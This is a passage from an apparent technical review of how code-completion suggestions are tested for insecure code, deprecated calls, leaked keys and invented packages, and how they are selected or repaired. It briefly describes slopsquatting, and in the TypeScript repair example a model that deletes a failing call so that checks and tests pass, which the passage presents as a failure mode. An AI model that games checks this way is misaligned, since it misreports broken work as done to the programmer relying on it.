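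x* = argmax P(x | y), over possible prompts x

Testers can look for insecure suggestions by finding the prompt that is most probable given the vulnerable code, which Majdinasab and colleagues describe as inverting the model. A tester without access to the model's internals can't compute the inverse, so CodeLMSec approximates it. It gives a language model a few examples of code with a particular weakness and has the model write new prompts that might precede such code. The tester then sends these prompts to the system under test and scans the completions with CodeQL.

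Researchers save the prompts that lead to vulnerable code in a fixed collection. Others can then test different models by running these prompts and counting the insecure completions, without repeating the search for prompts.

This selection makes the rates high by design. A model that fails on 40% of these prompts might fail far less often in ordinary use. The comparison is also unfair to any model used in the search, because the collection contains prompts that model had already failed on. And since the search relies on CodeQL to flag insecure code, it can collect prompts that only trigger CodeQL's false alarms.

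*PurpCode* (2025) reports results on CodeLMSec and on CyberSecEval, another security benchmark.

| Completions judged secure | CyberSecEval | CodeLMSec |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 64.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.5% | 57.8% |

Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 are practically tied on CyberSecEval but 14 points apart on CodeLMSec. The two benchmarks use different prompts, and the CyberSecEval figures come from Amazon's CodeGuru while the CodeLMSec figures come from CodeQL. The table can't show whether the prompts or the analysers matter more.

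### How scanners and scenarios set the rate

A static analyser recognises only patterns for which someone has written a rule. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an example from SecurityEval, a benchmark of 130 Python prompts. CodeQL found the expected weakness in 24 of Copilot's completions (18.46%), while people reading the same code found it in 96 (73.84%). CodeQL therefore caught at most a quarter of the weaknesses the readers reported. However, the readers knew which weakness each prompt was meant to produce and may have been too ready to see it.

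If a tester knows how often the scanner makes mistakes, the measured rate can be corrected. Let *r* be the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags, *f* the share of secure programs that it flags by mistake, and *m* the share of all programs that it flags. The true share of insecure programs is then:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

For example, suppose a scanner catches 60% of insecure programs (*r*) and wrongly flags 5% of secure ones (*f*). If it flags 27% of all programs, the share that is actually insecure is (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 40%. This correction only works if *r* and *f* were measured on code similar to the code being tested. A scanner may detect nearly every SQL injection and almost no missing permission checks, so its overall detection rate depends on how common each weakness is.

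Running an attack, as CWEval does, can show that a weakness is real, but a vulnerable program can pass if the test tries the wrong attack. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) notes that security tests need many cases before a pass is good evidence that a program is secure. With any detector, a program that does nothing will look secure unless the tester also checks that it works.

The choice of scenarios can matter more than the detector. In Pearce and colleagues' study, all 18 suggestions for one input-checking scenario were secure, while all 24 for a scenario about unchecked memory allocation were vulnerable. A different selection from their scenarios could therefore give any vulnerability rate from 0% to 100%. Santos de Moura and colleagues quote rates from other studies that range from 11% of PHP websites written by GPT-4 to 62% of C programs from nine models.

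The result can also depend on the programming language. In one CWEval task, which involves checking the signature on a login token, 73% of the 32 models' working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of their working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the signing method before it will read a token, so almost every Python program specified it. Much of the difference therefore comes from the library's design rather than the models' ability to write secure code.

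The rate of insecure suggestions in scenario tests is most useful for comparing two systems, or two versions of one system, on the same prompts with the same detector. Programmers can't use it to predict what share of the suggestions they get in future will be insecure.

### Undefined names and outdated calls

Much simpler tests can find simple coding errors. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023), by researchers at Amazon, describes a checker that parses the completed function into a syntax tree, records where each name gets a value and looks for undefined or unused names.

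The Amazon researchers applied it to one million Python function bodies written by publicly available models from 2023 or earlier. Undefined names and unused variables were the most common errors. An undefined name usually crashes the program when it reaches that line. An unused variable is harmless in itself, but it can indicate that the model left out a step or reached its length limit before finishing the function.

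Outdated calls are harder to judge because the code may be correct for one version of a library and wrong for another. For example, older programs use `append` to add rows to a table in the Python library pandas. The developers deprecated this function, meaning that programmers should stop using it, and removed it in version 2.0. A detector can look up each call in a list of deprecated functions, but it also needs to know which version the project uses, because `append` still works in older versions.

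*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested language models on completing calls to library functions, and every model suggested deprecated ones. How often they did so depended partly on the surrounding code, so the measured rate varies with the age of the test code, just as the rate of insecure suggestions varies with the scenarios tested. A newer model's training data may cover more of the replacements, but it can't include deprecations made after training ended.

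### Memorised passwords and keys

Public code contains millions of passwords and access keys that programmers left in by mistake, and a model can memorise them. Majdinasab and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found over 2,000 hard-coded credentials in Copilot's suggestions.

Many services issue keys in a fixed format, so a pattern search can find possible keys in a model's suggestions. A string in the right format may still be made up, so to show that the model memorised it, the tester has to find the same key in public code. Even then, the owner may have already cancelled it. A tester who sends more prompts will generally find more keys, so the number found isn't an error rate.

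### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes suggest installing a package that nobody has published. The installation usually fails, but an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, a trick known as slopsquatting. The next programmer who follows the suggestion will then install that code.

Testers can detect invented packages by checking whether the suggested names exist in the public package registry. In the first large study, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on about 40,000 programming questions in Python and JavaScript. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist, and there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

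Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent the same questions to five newer models.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
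| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst model by the first measure and the best by the second. It produced no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code can't include a package. About 3.1% of its answers with code included an invented package.

The rates in the table are about a fifth lower than those Churilov first published, partly because he corrected errors in the detector. He had used a saved list of packages that was older than the models' answers, so packages published in the meantime counted as invented. The detector also treated the name in an import statement as the package name. Python programmers write `import yaml`, for instance, but the package is called PyYAML. He fixed these errors by checking the live registries and allowing for import names.

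Churilov concludes that the 2026 models match the best commercial models from 2024, but he compares his corrected rates with the original study's uncorrected ones. He followed that study's method for extracting names, so some of the 2024 errors were probably correct import statements too. If so, the older commercial models were better than their published figures, and the newer models may be somewhat worse than them.

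The rate of invented packages also depends on the questions. Questions taken from the programming forum Stack Overflow led to invented packages in 2% to 3% of package mentions, compared with about 5% for questions written by a language model.

Small models, which are closest in size to those in completion systems, invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of the Python packages it named, and one with 6.7 billion invented 12.6%. In Rust, a less common language, the larger model invented 44.8%.

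Testers can also search automatically for prompts that make a model invent names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes a tool for this, HFuzzer, which generates varied programming tasks and found more distinct invented names than an earlier method. Like CodeLMSec's search, HFuzzer helps find faults but provides little evidence of how often they occur in normal use.

Attackers seem to have registered few of the invented names so far. Churilov found that about 1% had become real packages within six months, and those may not all be malicious. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

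## Can a better suggestion be chosen from several candidates?

Repair by selection means generating several suggestions and showing the programmer the best one. CCTEST picks the suggestion that most resembles the others, assuming that a typical suggestion is more likely to be right than an unusual one. This filters out obviously bad suggestions but hardly helps distinguish a correct one from a plausible mistake. In a 2026 comparison of seven models, selection by textual agreement achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement, while methods that ran or analysed the candidates achieved between a third and 60%.

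### CCTEST picks an average suggestion

Once CCTEST has removed the outliers, it computes the average edit similarity s̄ over all pairs of the remaining suggestions. It also computes each suggestion's own average similarity to the others, s̄ᵢ, and returns the suggestion for which the two are closest:

choose the oᵢ with the smallest |s̄ᵢ − s̄|

In the earlier example of five suggestions, CCTEST removed E. The six scores among the other four average .750.

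| | Average similarity to the others | Distance from .750 |
|---|---|---|
| A | .767 | .017 |
| B | .800 | .050 |
| C | .783 | .033 |
| D | .650 | .100 |

CCTEST returns A. Ordinary similarity voting returns the suggestion with the highest average, which is B.

Voting selects the suggestion most similar to the others, whereas CCTEST selects the one whose average similarity to the others is closest to the overall average. CCTEST can therefore reject a suggestion for being too similar to the others. For example, five suggestions might remain after CCTEST removes the outliers. Three are identical, a fourth is 80% similar to those three, and a fifth is 40% similar to all the rest. The overall average is .70, the identical suggestions average .80 each, and the fourth averages exactly .70. CCTEST returns the fourth suggestion, although three variants of the prompt produced the same alternative.

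Li and colleagues say they aim to find the suggestion closest to the group's average appearance, which sounds more like voting. They don't compare the two rules, so it is unclear how much the difference matters in practice.

The chosen suggestion may also need editing before the programmer can use it. If CCTEST renamed a parameter to `Param1`, the suggestion may refer to `Param1`, which doesn't exist in the programmer's file. This would happen often, since prompts with renamed variables account for 55% of the gain in edit similarity on LeetCode and 63% on CodeSearchNet in Li and colleagues' breakdown. A working tool would have to change the names back.

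### What the gains of 40% and 67% measure

Li and colleagues compared the suggestions before and after repair with the deleted second halves of the functions. On average, BLEU rose by 40% and edit similarity by 67%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30 to 42 would count as 40%.

| Relative gain | BLEU, LeetCode | BLEU, CodeSearchNet | Edit similarity, LeetCode | Edit similarity, CodeSearchNet |
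|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 21.2% | 34.0% | 4.8% | 38.8% |
| CodeGen-6B | 32.8% | 21.0% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 52.7% | 54.7% | 100.7% | 110.8% |
| Average of eight systems | 40.2% | 40.3% | 62.0% | 72.9% |

Relative gains look largest for systems with low initial scores. Edit similarity can't exceed 100%, so a system whose score rose by 110.8% must have started below 48%. Copilot, the strongest system, gained only 4.77% in edit similarity on LeetCode. It may have memorised some of those solutions, which would leave little to improve.

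Both scores are higher when a suggestion is more similar to the original code, so replacing an excessively long suggestion with one of normal length can raise them even if the new suggestion contains a bug. Li and colleagues state that CCTEST isn't guaranteed to turn a wrong suggestion into a correct one.

Twelve experts, four industrial developers and eight academic researchers, rated original and repaired suggestions for 60 prompts without knowing which was which. Six experts rated each pair on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 2.32 for the original suggestions and 3.16 for the repaired ones, and the experts considered the repaired version worse in 2.2% of cases.

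The experts' ratings are better evidence that the repairs are useful, because the experts didn't have to reward resemblance to the original. But the repaired suggestions scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The other 97.8% of cases include ties as well as improvements, and the experts judged satisfaction rather than running the code.

In addition to the 82 seconds of GPU time per seed, finding the outliers and choosing a replacement took 1.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. This step alone took more than twice JetBrains' target of 500 milliseconds for a whole request. Li and colleagues acknowledge the delay but consider it acceptable given the improvement. They suggest that the provider run CCTEST, since users may have to pay for every request.

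A current completion model would be much faster, and a provider could process the ten prompts in parallel, but each suggestion would still need about ten times the computing power.

It is also unclear whether rewriting the prompt contributes anything to the repair. Li and colleagues didn't compare CCTEST with voting over repeated samples of the unchanged prompt. They switched off sampling for the open models, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same suggestion. Any method that generates ten suggestions and discards the strangest might achieve similar gains. When Wang and Zhu made this comparison for detecting faults, repeating the original description accounted for most of what their method found.

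### Voting, asking a model and training a selector

Guo and colleagues tested selection on their 546 bug-prone Java lines, where models had written the historical bug about as often as its fix. They tried three ways of choosing among several suggestions:

- Similarity voting picks the suggestion with the highest average similarity to the others.
- A language model reads the unfinished code and the candidates, then names the best one.
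- A trained selector picks the line that it considers least likely to be defective. Guo and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 bug fixes from Java projects.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues took the candidates from seven models at the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. They repeated this at 16 temperatures. The averages below, calculated from their results, show how many of the 546 suggestions were in each category.

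| | Correct | Buggy | Neither | Correct as a share of correct and buggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity voting | 166 | 160 | 219 | 51.0% |
| Asking a model | 149 | 156 | 242 | 48.9% |
| Trained selector | 110 | 126 | 310 | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 182 | 166 | 198 | 52.4% |

Voting did best of the three methods, but GPT-4o alone produced more correct suggestions. Voting counts every model equally, so several weak models can outvote the best one. The trained selector reached 58.0% in one setting, but the temperature was so high that only 119 suggestions resembled either the bug or the fix.

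Guo and colleagues also used voting to choose among each model's own suggestions from six temperatures. For StarCoder2, a single temperature produced an average of 78 correct and 88 buggy suggestions, while voting produced 126 correct and 141 buggy ones. Voting replaced many irrelevant suggestions with relevant ones, but relevant suggestions were as likely to be buggy as before.

This may also explain why CCTEST can please human raters without making code much more reliable. A suggestion that resembles the others is usually at least an attempt at the right task.

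The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, because Guo and colleagues' loose text comparison could hide part of it.

### Why a majority can be wrong together

Voting works well if errors are independent and varied. If a model writes the correct line 60% of the time on every prompt and otherwise writes the same wrong line, a majority vote among nine independent suggestions is correct about 73% of the time.

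Voting among several suggestions may not improve accuracy when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the model writes the correct line 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half, and its wrong suggestions for a given prompt all contain the same bug. One suggestion per prompt gives an accuracy of 50%. A vote among nine is correct 98% of the time on the easy prompts and 2% of the time on the hard ones, so the results are more consistent but accuracy is still 50%.

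Rewriting the hard prompts could help if a different name led the model to the right answer, as it seemed to for GPT-J in the `canConvert` example. But the vote would select the right answer only if it appeared more often than the buggy one.

### Choosing by running the code

Tests can separate two suggestions that look almost the same, but the programmer has usually not written any yet. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the language model write the tests too. Their method, also called CodeT, works as follows:

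1. The model writes up to 100 solutions to a problem and, separately, up to 500 tests. Each test consists of an input and the output that the model expects.
2. CodeT runs every solution on every test.
3. It puts solutions that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
4. It scores each group by multiplying the number of solutions in it by the number of tests they pass, and returns a solution from the group with the highest score.

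If two solutions pass the same three tests, their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A lone solution that passes four tests scores 1 × 4 = 4, so it ranks lower even though it passes more tests. The model also writes the tests, and this scoring protects the method against faulty ones.

One problem asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The correct solutions formed a group of 61 and passed 218 tests. Another 30 solutions wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 tests. Counting tests alone would have selected the wrong group, but CodeT multiplies the number of solutions in a group by the number of tests they pass. The correct group scored 13,298 and the other scored 6,780, so CodeT chose correctly.

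With the Codex model code-davinci-002, CodeT raised the pass rate on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. When Chen and colleagues instead grouped solutions by their outputs and took the largest group, without using the expected answers, the pass rate reached only 55.1%, so for this model the expected answers contributed more than agreement among solutions did. For CodeGen-16B, grouping by outputs did slightly worse than picking a solution at random.

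Better tests helped weaker models. CodeGen-16B's pass rate rose from 29.7% to 36.7% with its own tests and to 47.7% with tests written by code-davinci-002. A provider could therefore use a small model for suggestions and a larger one for tests, if there were time to run the tests.

CodeT assumes that wrong solutions rarely behave alike, but they sometimes do. In one problem, the order in which to sort a list depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the sum of the first and last numbers. Three solutions computed this correctly, but four added all the numbers, and CodeT returned the wrong version. With another Codex model, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 of 164 problems even though a correct solution was available. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the model misunderstanding the description. Such a misunderstanding can affect the tests as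 well as the code.

A later paper, *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), tries to make the tests more reliable by using the same agreement between code and tests to filter out invalid tests. It also has the model check its candidate solutions and looks for agreement among several generated versions of the tests before comparing the solutions with the tests. This doesn't require a known correct solution, but agreement still can't prove that a test is right.

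### A current comparison

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEP, a method that looks for differences between programs without generating tests. SEP first discards any program that fails the examples in the problem description. It then uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values and records the conditions they must meet. A solver searches for an input on which two programs give different results. SEP groups together programs for which the solver finds no such input and returns one from the largest group.

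In one problem, the program must find the largest product of any non-empty selection of numbers from a list. All ten candidates passed the examples. For the list `[0, 0, -1]`, one program returned 0 and another returned 1, so SEP put them in different groups. It eventually found four groups, the largest of which contained seven programs, all correct.

Cho and colleagues compared SEP with other methods on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems. They used seven open models with about 4 to 20 billion parameters. The smallest is close in size to JetBrains' Mellum. Each model generated ten programs per problem. The averages below show how often the chosen program was correct.

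| Method of choosing | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| The model judges its own programs | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| Agreement in text and syntax | 76.8% | 57.4% |
| Agreement in a neural network's representation of the code | 77.6% | 58.7% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SRank, which also compares CodeT's groups with each other | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
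| Perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

On HumanEval+, a perfect choice among the candidates would score about 12 percentage points higher than a random one. Choosing by textual agreement added 1.4 points, CodeT added 3.8 and SEP added 7.1. Asking a model to judge its own programs helped least. In five of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, its choice was worse than a random one.

Much of SEP's lead comes from its filter, which uses examples with known answers. Without the filter, SEP's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, which would put it slightly below CodeT on both. The filter also roughly halved the number of problems where most programs in the largest group were wrong, from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+ and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench. A few reliable answers did more to prevent wrong majorities than a more precise way of measuring agreement. However,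 a programmer in the middle of writing a function will often have no examples with known answers.

More candidates brought diminishing returns. SEP reached 80.8% on HumanEval+ with five programs per problem, 82.6% with ten and 82.7% with 20.

With ten candidates, SEP's analysis took about eight seconds per HumanEval+ problem on an ordinary processor. CodeT needed about 68 seconds per problem on a powerful GPU just to generate its tests. Because the hardware differs, these times don't show which method needs less computation. Both would be too slow for inline suggestions.

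### Can the model's confidence identify the best suggestion?

A completion system can rank suggestions almost for free by the model's confidence in them. It can average the probabilities of a suggestion's tokens or multiply them:

average confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

total confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ranking suggestions by the product of their token probabilities favours short ones. If each token has a probability of 95%, the product is about 60% for ten tokens and 36% for 20, while the average is 95% in both cases.

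A model's confidence measures how probable the text is, and buggy code can be highly probable. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had three models complete single lines in functions from real Python projects, then ran the projects' tests. Only 52% of the lines with an average token probability above 90% passed, compared with about a third of all lines. Confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but a programmer who took 90% at face value would trust the suggestions far too much.

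A model is well calibrated if its suggestions with a confidence of 70% are correct 70% of the time. To measure this, Spiess and colleagues used the Brier score *B*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. They compared it with the score from always stating the overall success rate *r*:

skill = 1 − B / (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1. One who always states the overall success rate has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than that has a negative skill. GPT-3.5 completed about 33% of the lines correctly, so always stating 33% gives a Brier score of 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22. Using the model's average token probability as the forecast gave 0.41, almost twice as much error.

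| GPT-3.5's confidence in completed lines | Skill | Skill after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Product of token probabilities | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Probability of answering "true" when asked if the code is correct | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| A number that the model states when asked | −0.92 | 0.00 |

Rescaling uses past suggestions with known outcomes to convert the model's confidence into more realistic probabilities. It corrected the overconfidence of the token probabilities, leaving them slightly informative. The model's own assessment of its code had no skill even after rescaling. Spiess and colleagues raised its skill score to 0.15 by including similar earlier examples in the question to GPT-3.5. Germany's weather service treats a score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

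Rescaling has to suit the task. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a rescaling on line completion and then used it for writing whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. Rescaling could also require more than 64 examples with known outcomes before it helped.

However, rescaling doesn't help to choose among suggestions for the same prompt, because the one with the highest confidence still gets the highest estimated probability. It is more useful for deciding whether to show a suggestion at all. The experiment also used only one completion per prompt. It shows that confidence can help to separate the lines a model gets right from those it gets wrong, but it doesn't test whether the most confident of ten candidates is the best.

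These models are old, but the problem persists. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) cites recent work in which both token probabilities and models' self-assessments often failed to indicate whether code worked. The study also examines security, where a suggestion given with high confidence may work and still be vulnerable. A newer model can assign full confidence to a mistake it copies, as GPT-4o did in the flags example.

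### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity voting | Several suggestions | Returns an error that most of them share |
| CCTEST | Up to ten requests, and a tool that rewrites code in the language | The same, and it may pass over the most common answer |
| Asking a model to choose | Several suggestions and another model call | Often little better than a random choice |
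| Trained selector | Several suggestions and many known bug fixes for training | Did worse than voting on bug-prone lines |
| CodeT | Code that runs, a description of the task and generated tests | Code and tests can share a misunderstanding |
| SEP | Complete Python functions, and preferably examples with known answers | Can miss differences that are hard to find |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | Natural-looking bugs can score highly |

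Someone testing a closed completion system from outside can use voting or CCTEST on any code it returns. CodeT and SEP also work from outside, but only on programs that run. The provider can also use token probabilities, the only evidence in the table that requires no additional model call or analysis.

The stronger methods suit a complete function with a clear description better than half a line in an unfinished file. They also suit a coding agent, which has time to run several versions before showing one. But selection can't help when every candidate is wrong, which happened for about 30% of the problems on LiveCodeBench even with ten programs to choose from.

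## Can a faulty suggestion be corrected automatically?

When every candidate is wrong, a completion system has to change one or write another. Repair by correction does this in response to a detected error, such as a compiler message or a failed test. Language models can often use this feedback to write a fix, but a fix that passes the check may still be wrong. In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2022) obtained 74 patches that passed the available tests, but only 20 were correct.

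### Detect, locate, change, check

Most repair systems work in a loop:

1. A parser, compiler, static analyser or set of tests checks the code and reports an error.
2. The system locates the fault. A compiler names the line. A failed test usually doesn't, so repair tools look for lines that failing tests run more often than passing ones.
3. A repair tool or language model receives the code and the error message and returns a changed version.
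4. The same check runs again. The loop stops if the code passes or the system has used up its rounds. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

*A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025, since updated) compares 66 repair systems released up to April 2026. Some run steps in an order their designers fixed in advance, while others let the model decide what to run next, as a coding agent does. Yang and colleagues warn that scores on the same benchmark often can't be compared, because studies use different versions of it or allow different numbers of attempts, and some tell the system where the fault is.

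The following TypeScript function should report whether a piece of text is a whole number. It adapts an example from Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, where the model CodeLlama 34B passed the wrong kind of value to `parseInt`:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num, 10) === num;
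}
```

`parseInt` reads a whole number from text, but `num` is already a number, so the compiler reports an argument of the wrong type. A model that receives this message can change the call to `parseInt(num.toString(), 10)`. The function then compiles and works correctly. For `"3.5"`, `parseInt` returns 3, which doesn't equal 3.5, so the result is false.

The model could also delete the call that caused the error and leave `return !isNaN(num);`. This compiles too, but the function now accepts any number, including `"3.5"`. Tests with `"12"` and `"abc"` would still pass, so the loop would stop and report success.

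### Repairing from failed tests

Fan and colleagues' 74 patches repaired programs written by Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot. The researchers chose 113 LeetCode tasks published after Codex's training data ended, so that it couldn't have memorised the solutions. Codex solved 46 of the tasks, and its five best attempts at each of the other 67 gave 335 wrong programs.

Two existing tools then tried to repair these programs: TBar, which applies a list of common fixes, and Recoder, a model trained on human patches. Both checked their patches against the one to three example tests in the task description. TBar produced 38 patches that passed these tests, but only nine also passed LeetCode's hidden tests. Recoder produced 36, of which 11 passed the hidden tests. With so few examples, a patch can easily pass them without solving the task. Neither tool correctly repaired any program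 that needed changes in several places.

Fan and colleagues also tried a version of Codex that edits code on instruction. It fixed 15 programs when told only to fix the bug, 11 when given a line number and 16 when given the text of a suspicious statement. In half of those 16 repairs, Codex changed code outside the quoted statement. The location was useful as a hint, but a tool that can edit only the suspicious line would have missed these fixes.

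One program had to rearrange a number's digits into the smallest possible value. Its loop collected digits only while the number was greater than zero, so it ignored negative numbers. TBar changed the condition to "not equal to zero", and the program passed the example tests. It then failed on LeetCode with an index error, because for the input 0 the loop collected no digits and the program tried to read from an empty list. Given the name of this error, Codex added a check for an empty list, which made the program correct.

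In 57% of the 335 programs, however, Codex had used an algorithm that didn't suit the task, so no small change could repair them.

### Repairing or starting again

Each repair needs another model call, which could produce a fresh program instead. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two at equal cost. In self-repair, a model reads the error message, explains what went wrong and rewrites its own program. If it writes *n* programs and repairs each one *r* times, the total number of programs is:

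n + n × r

Olausson and colleagues compared this with generating the same number of programs from scratch. In both cases, they counted a task as solved if at least one program passed all the tests.

On 300 tasks from APPS, a benchmark of interview and contest problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how it divided its attempts between writing new programs and repairing them. Writing ten programs and repairing each once gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of writing 20 new programs. Writing two programs and trying ten repairs on each gave only 0.97 times the pass rate of writing 22 new programs. Repairing a more varied set presumably worked better because the set was more likely to include a program that was nearly right.

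A repair method should be compared with a fresh attempt at the tasks the model has just failed, which are harder than average. The model in the earlier example succeeds 80% of the time on half of its tasks and 20% on the other half, or 50% overall. After a failure, there is an 80% chance that the task is one of the hard ones, so a fresh attempt succeeds only 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% of the time. A repair method that fixes 40% of failures is therefore worth using, even though 40% is below the model's overall success rate.

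The main difficulty in repair was diagnosing the fault. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failed GPT-4 programs and had 16 people explain the faults. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it worked from its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it worked from the human ones. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and seven of the human ones were obviously inaccurate. Weaker models also made better repairs when a stronger model explained the fault.

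These models date from 2023, and the loop had access to the benchmark's full set of tests, which a half-written function in an editor lacks.

### How gains shrink with each round

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, measured how much each additional repair helps. They tested four existing tools and a simple chat loop, each with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and the older GPT-4o mini. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages. Each system could make up to ten repairs.

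| Relative rise in completed tasks | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
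| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

A rise from 8% to 78% of tasks would count as an increase of about 870%. OpenCodeInterpreter gained so much from its first repair because, in one version, it did not see the tests until then. Much of that gain comes from seeing the tests, which were available from the start in the other version, so it is weak evidence of the model's skill at debugging.

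Kiecker and colleagues conclude that three or four repairs bring most of the benefit. Compounding the average gains they report supports this. The first three repairs produced about two thirds of INTERVENOR's total gain over ten rounds, about three quarters of the chat loop's, and more than 90% of the gain for each of the others.

Kiecker and colleagues didn't repeat every run, so small differences between rounds may be due to chance. They also didn't compare the repairs with fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying again. However, the models ran at a low temperature and would probably have repeated many of their first answers.

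Even three repairs are too slow for inline completion. A JetBrains request typically takes 400 milliseconds, so one suggestion and three repairs would take 1.6 seconds, plus the time for the checks.

### Repairing from analyser warnings

A static analyser can supply feedback for code that has no tests. With such feedback, Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of the security weaknesses that Fu and colleagues had found on GitHub.

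A security warning usually identifies the weakness and the line, so the model has less to diagnose than after a failed test. In the mailing-list example, a warning about SQL injection points to the line that pastes the email address into the database command. The model can fix this by passing the address separately. Deleting the command would also clear the warning, but the function would then no longer remove anyone from the list. A second scan would pass both versions, so the loop also needs a test that checks whether an address is removed.

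The loop also leaves alone any weakness for which the analyser has no rule.

### Repairing prompts that contain bugs

An ordinary repair loop works on finished code, but the fault may already be in the programmer's draft. Dinh and colleagues tried correcting the fault at two points.

Their first method rewrites a line of the draft before completing it. It scores each token in the draft by subtracting the model's probability for that token from its probability for the most likely token at the same position. If the model gives `!=` a probability of 0.7 and the draft's `==` a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.5. Another model, InCoder-6B, then rewrites the line with the highest score. The second method completes the draft unchanged, then runs RealiT, a model trained to fix misused variables and wrong operators, on the whole program.

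| CodeGen-2B pass rate | buggy-HumanEval, buggy prompt | buggy-HumanEval, clean prompt | buggy-FixEval, buggy prompt | buggy-FixEval, clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.1% | 54.9% | 4.3% | 37.8% |
| Rewrite the prompt first | 24.9% | 49.6% | 7.2% | 37.0% |
| Repair the finished program | 23.6% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Discard the draft | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Both methods helped a lot with flipped operators, the kind of mistake RealiT was designed to fix. They helped much less with real contest mistakes, where discarding the draft worked best. Real mistakes can involve several lines, and the unusual token isn't always the wrong one.

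Correction also damages good code. Rewriting the prompt before completion raised the pass rate on buggy-HumanEval by 21.8 points for buggy prompts but lowered it by 5.3 points for clean ones. It therefore raises the overall pass rate only if more than 5.3 / (21.8 + 5.3), or about 20%, of prompts contain a bug. On buggy-FixEval, the threshold is about 22%. The thresholds for repairing the finished program are much higher, at 57% on buggy-HumanEval and 98% on buggy-FixEval.

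Changing only the lines that score above a threshold can limit the damage from automatic correction. On buggy-FixEval, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased the pass rate for clean prompts from 14.6% to 37.0%, while the rate for buggy prompts stayed at about 7%.

### Replacing deprecated calls

Deprecated calls are easier to correct because a library's developers usually document the replacement. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* proposes two lightweight ways to repair these calls, as baselines for later work.

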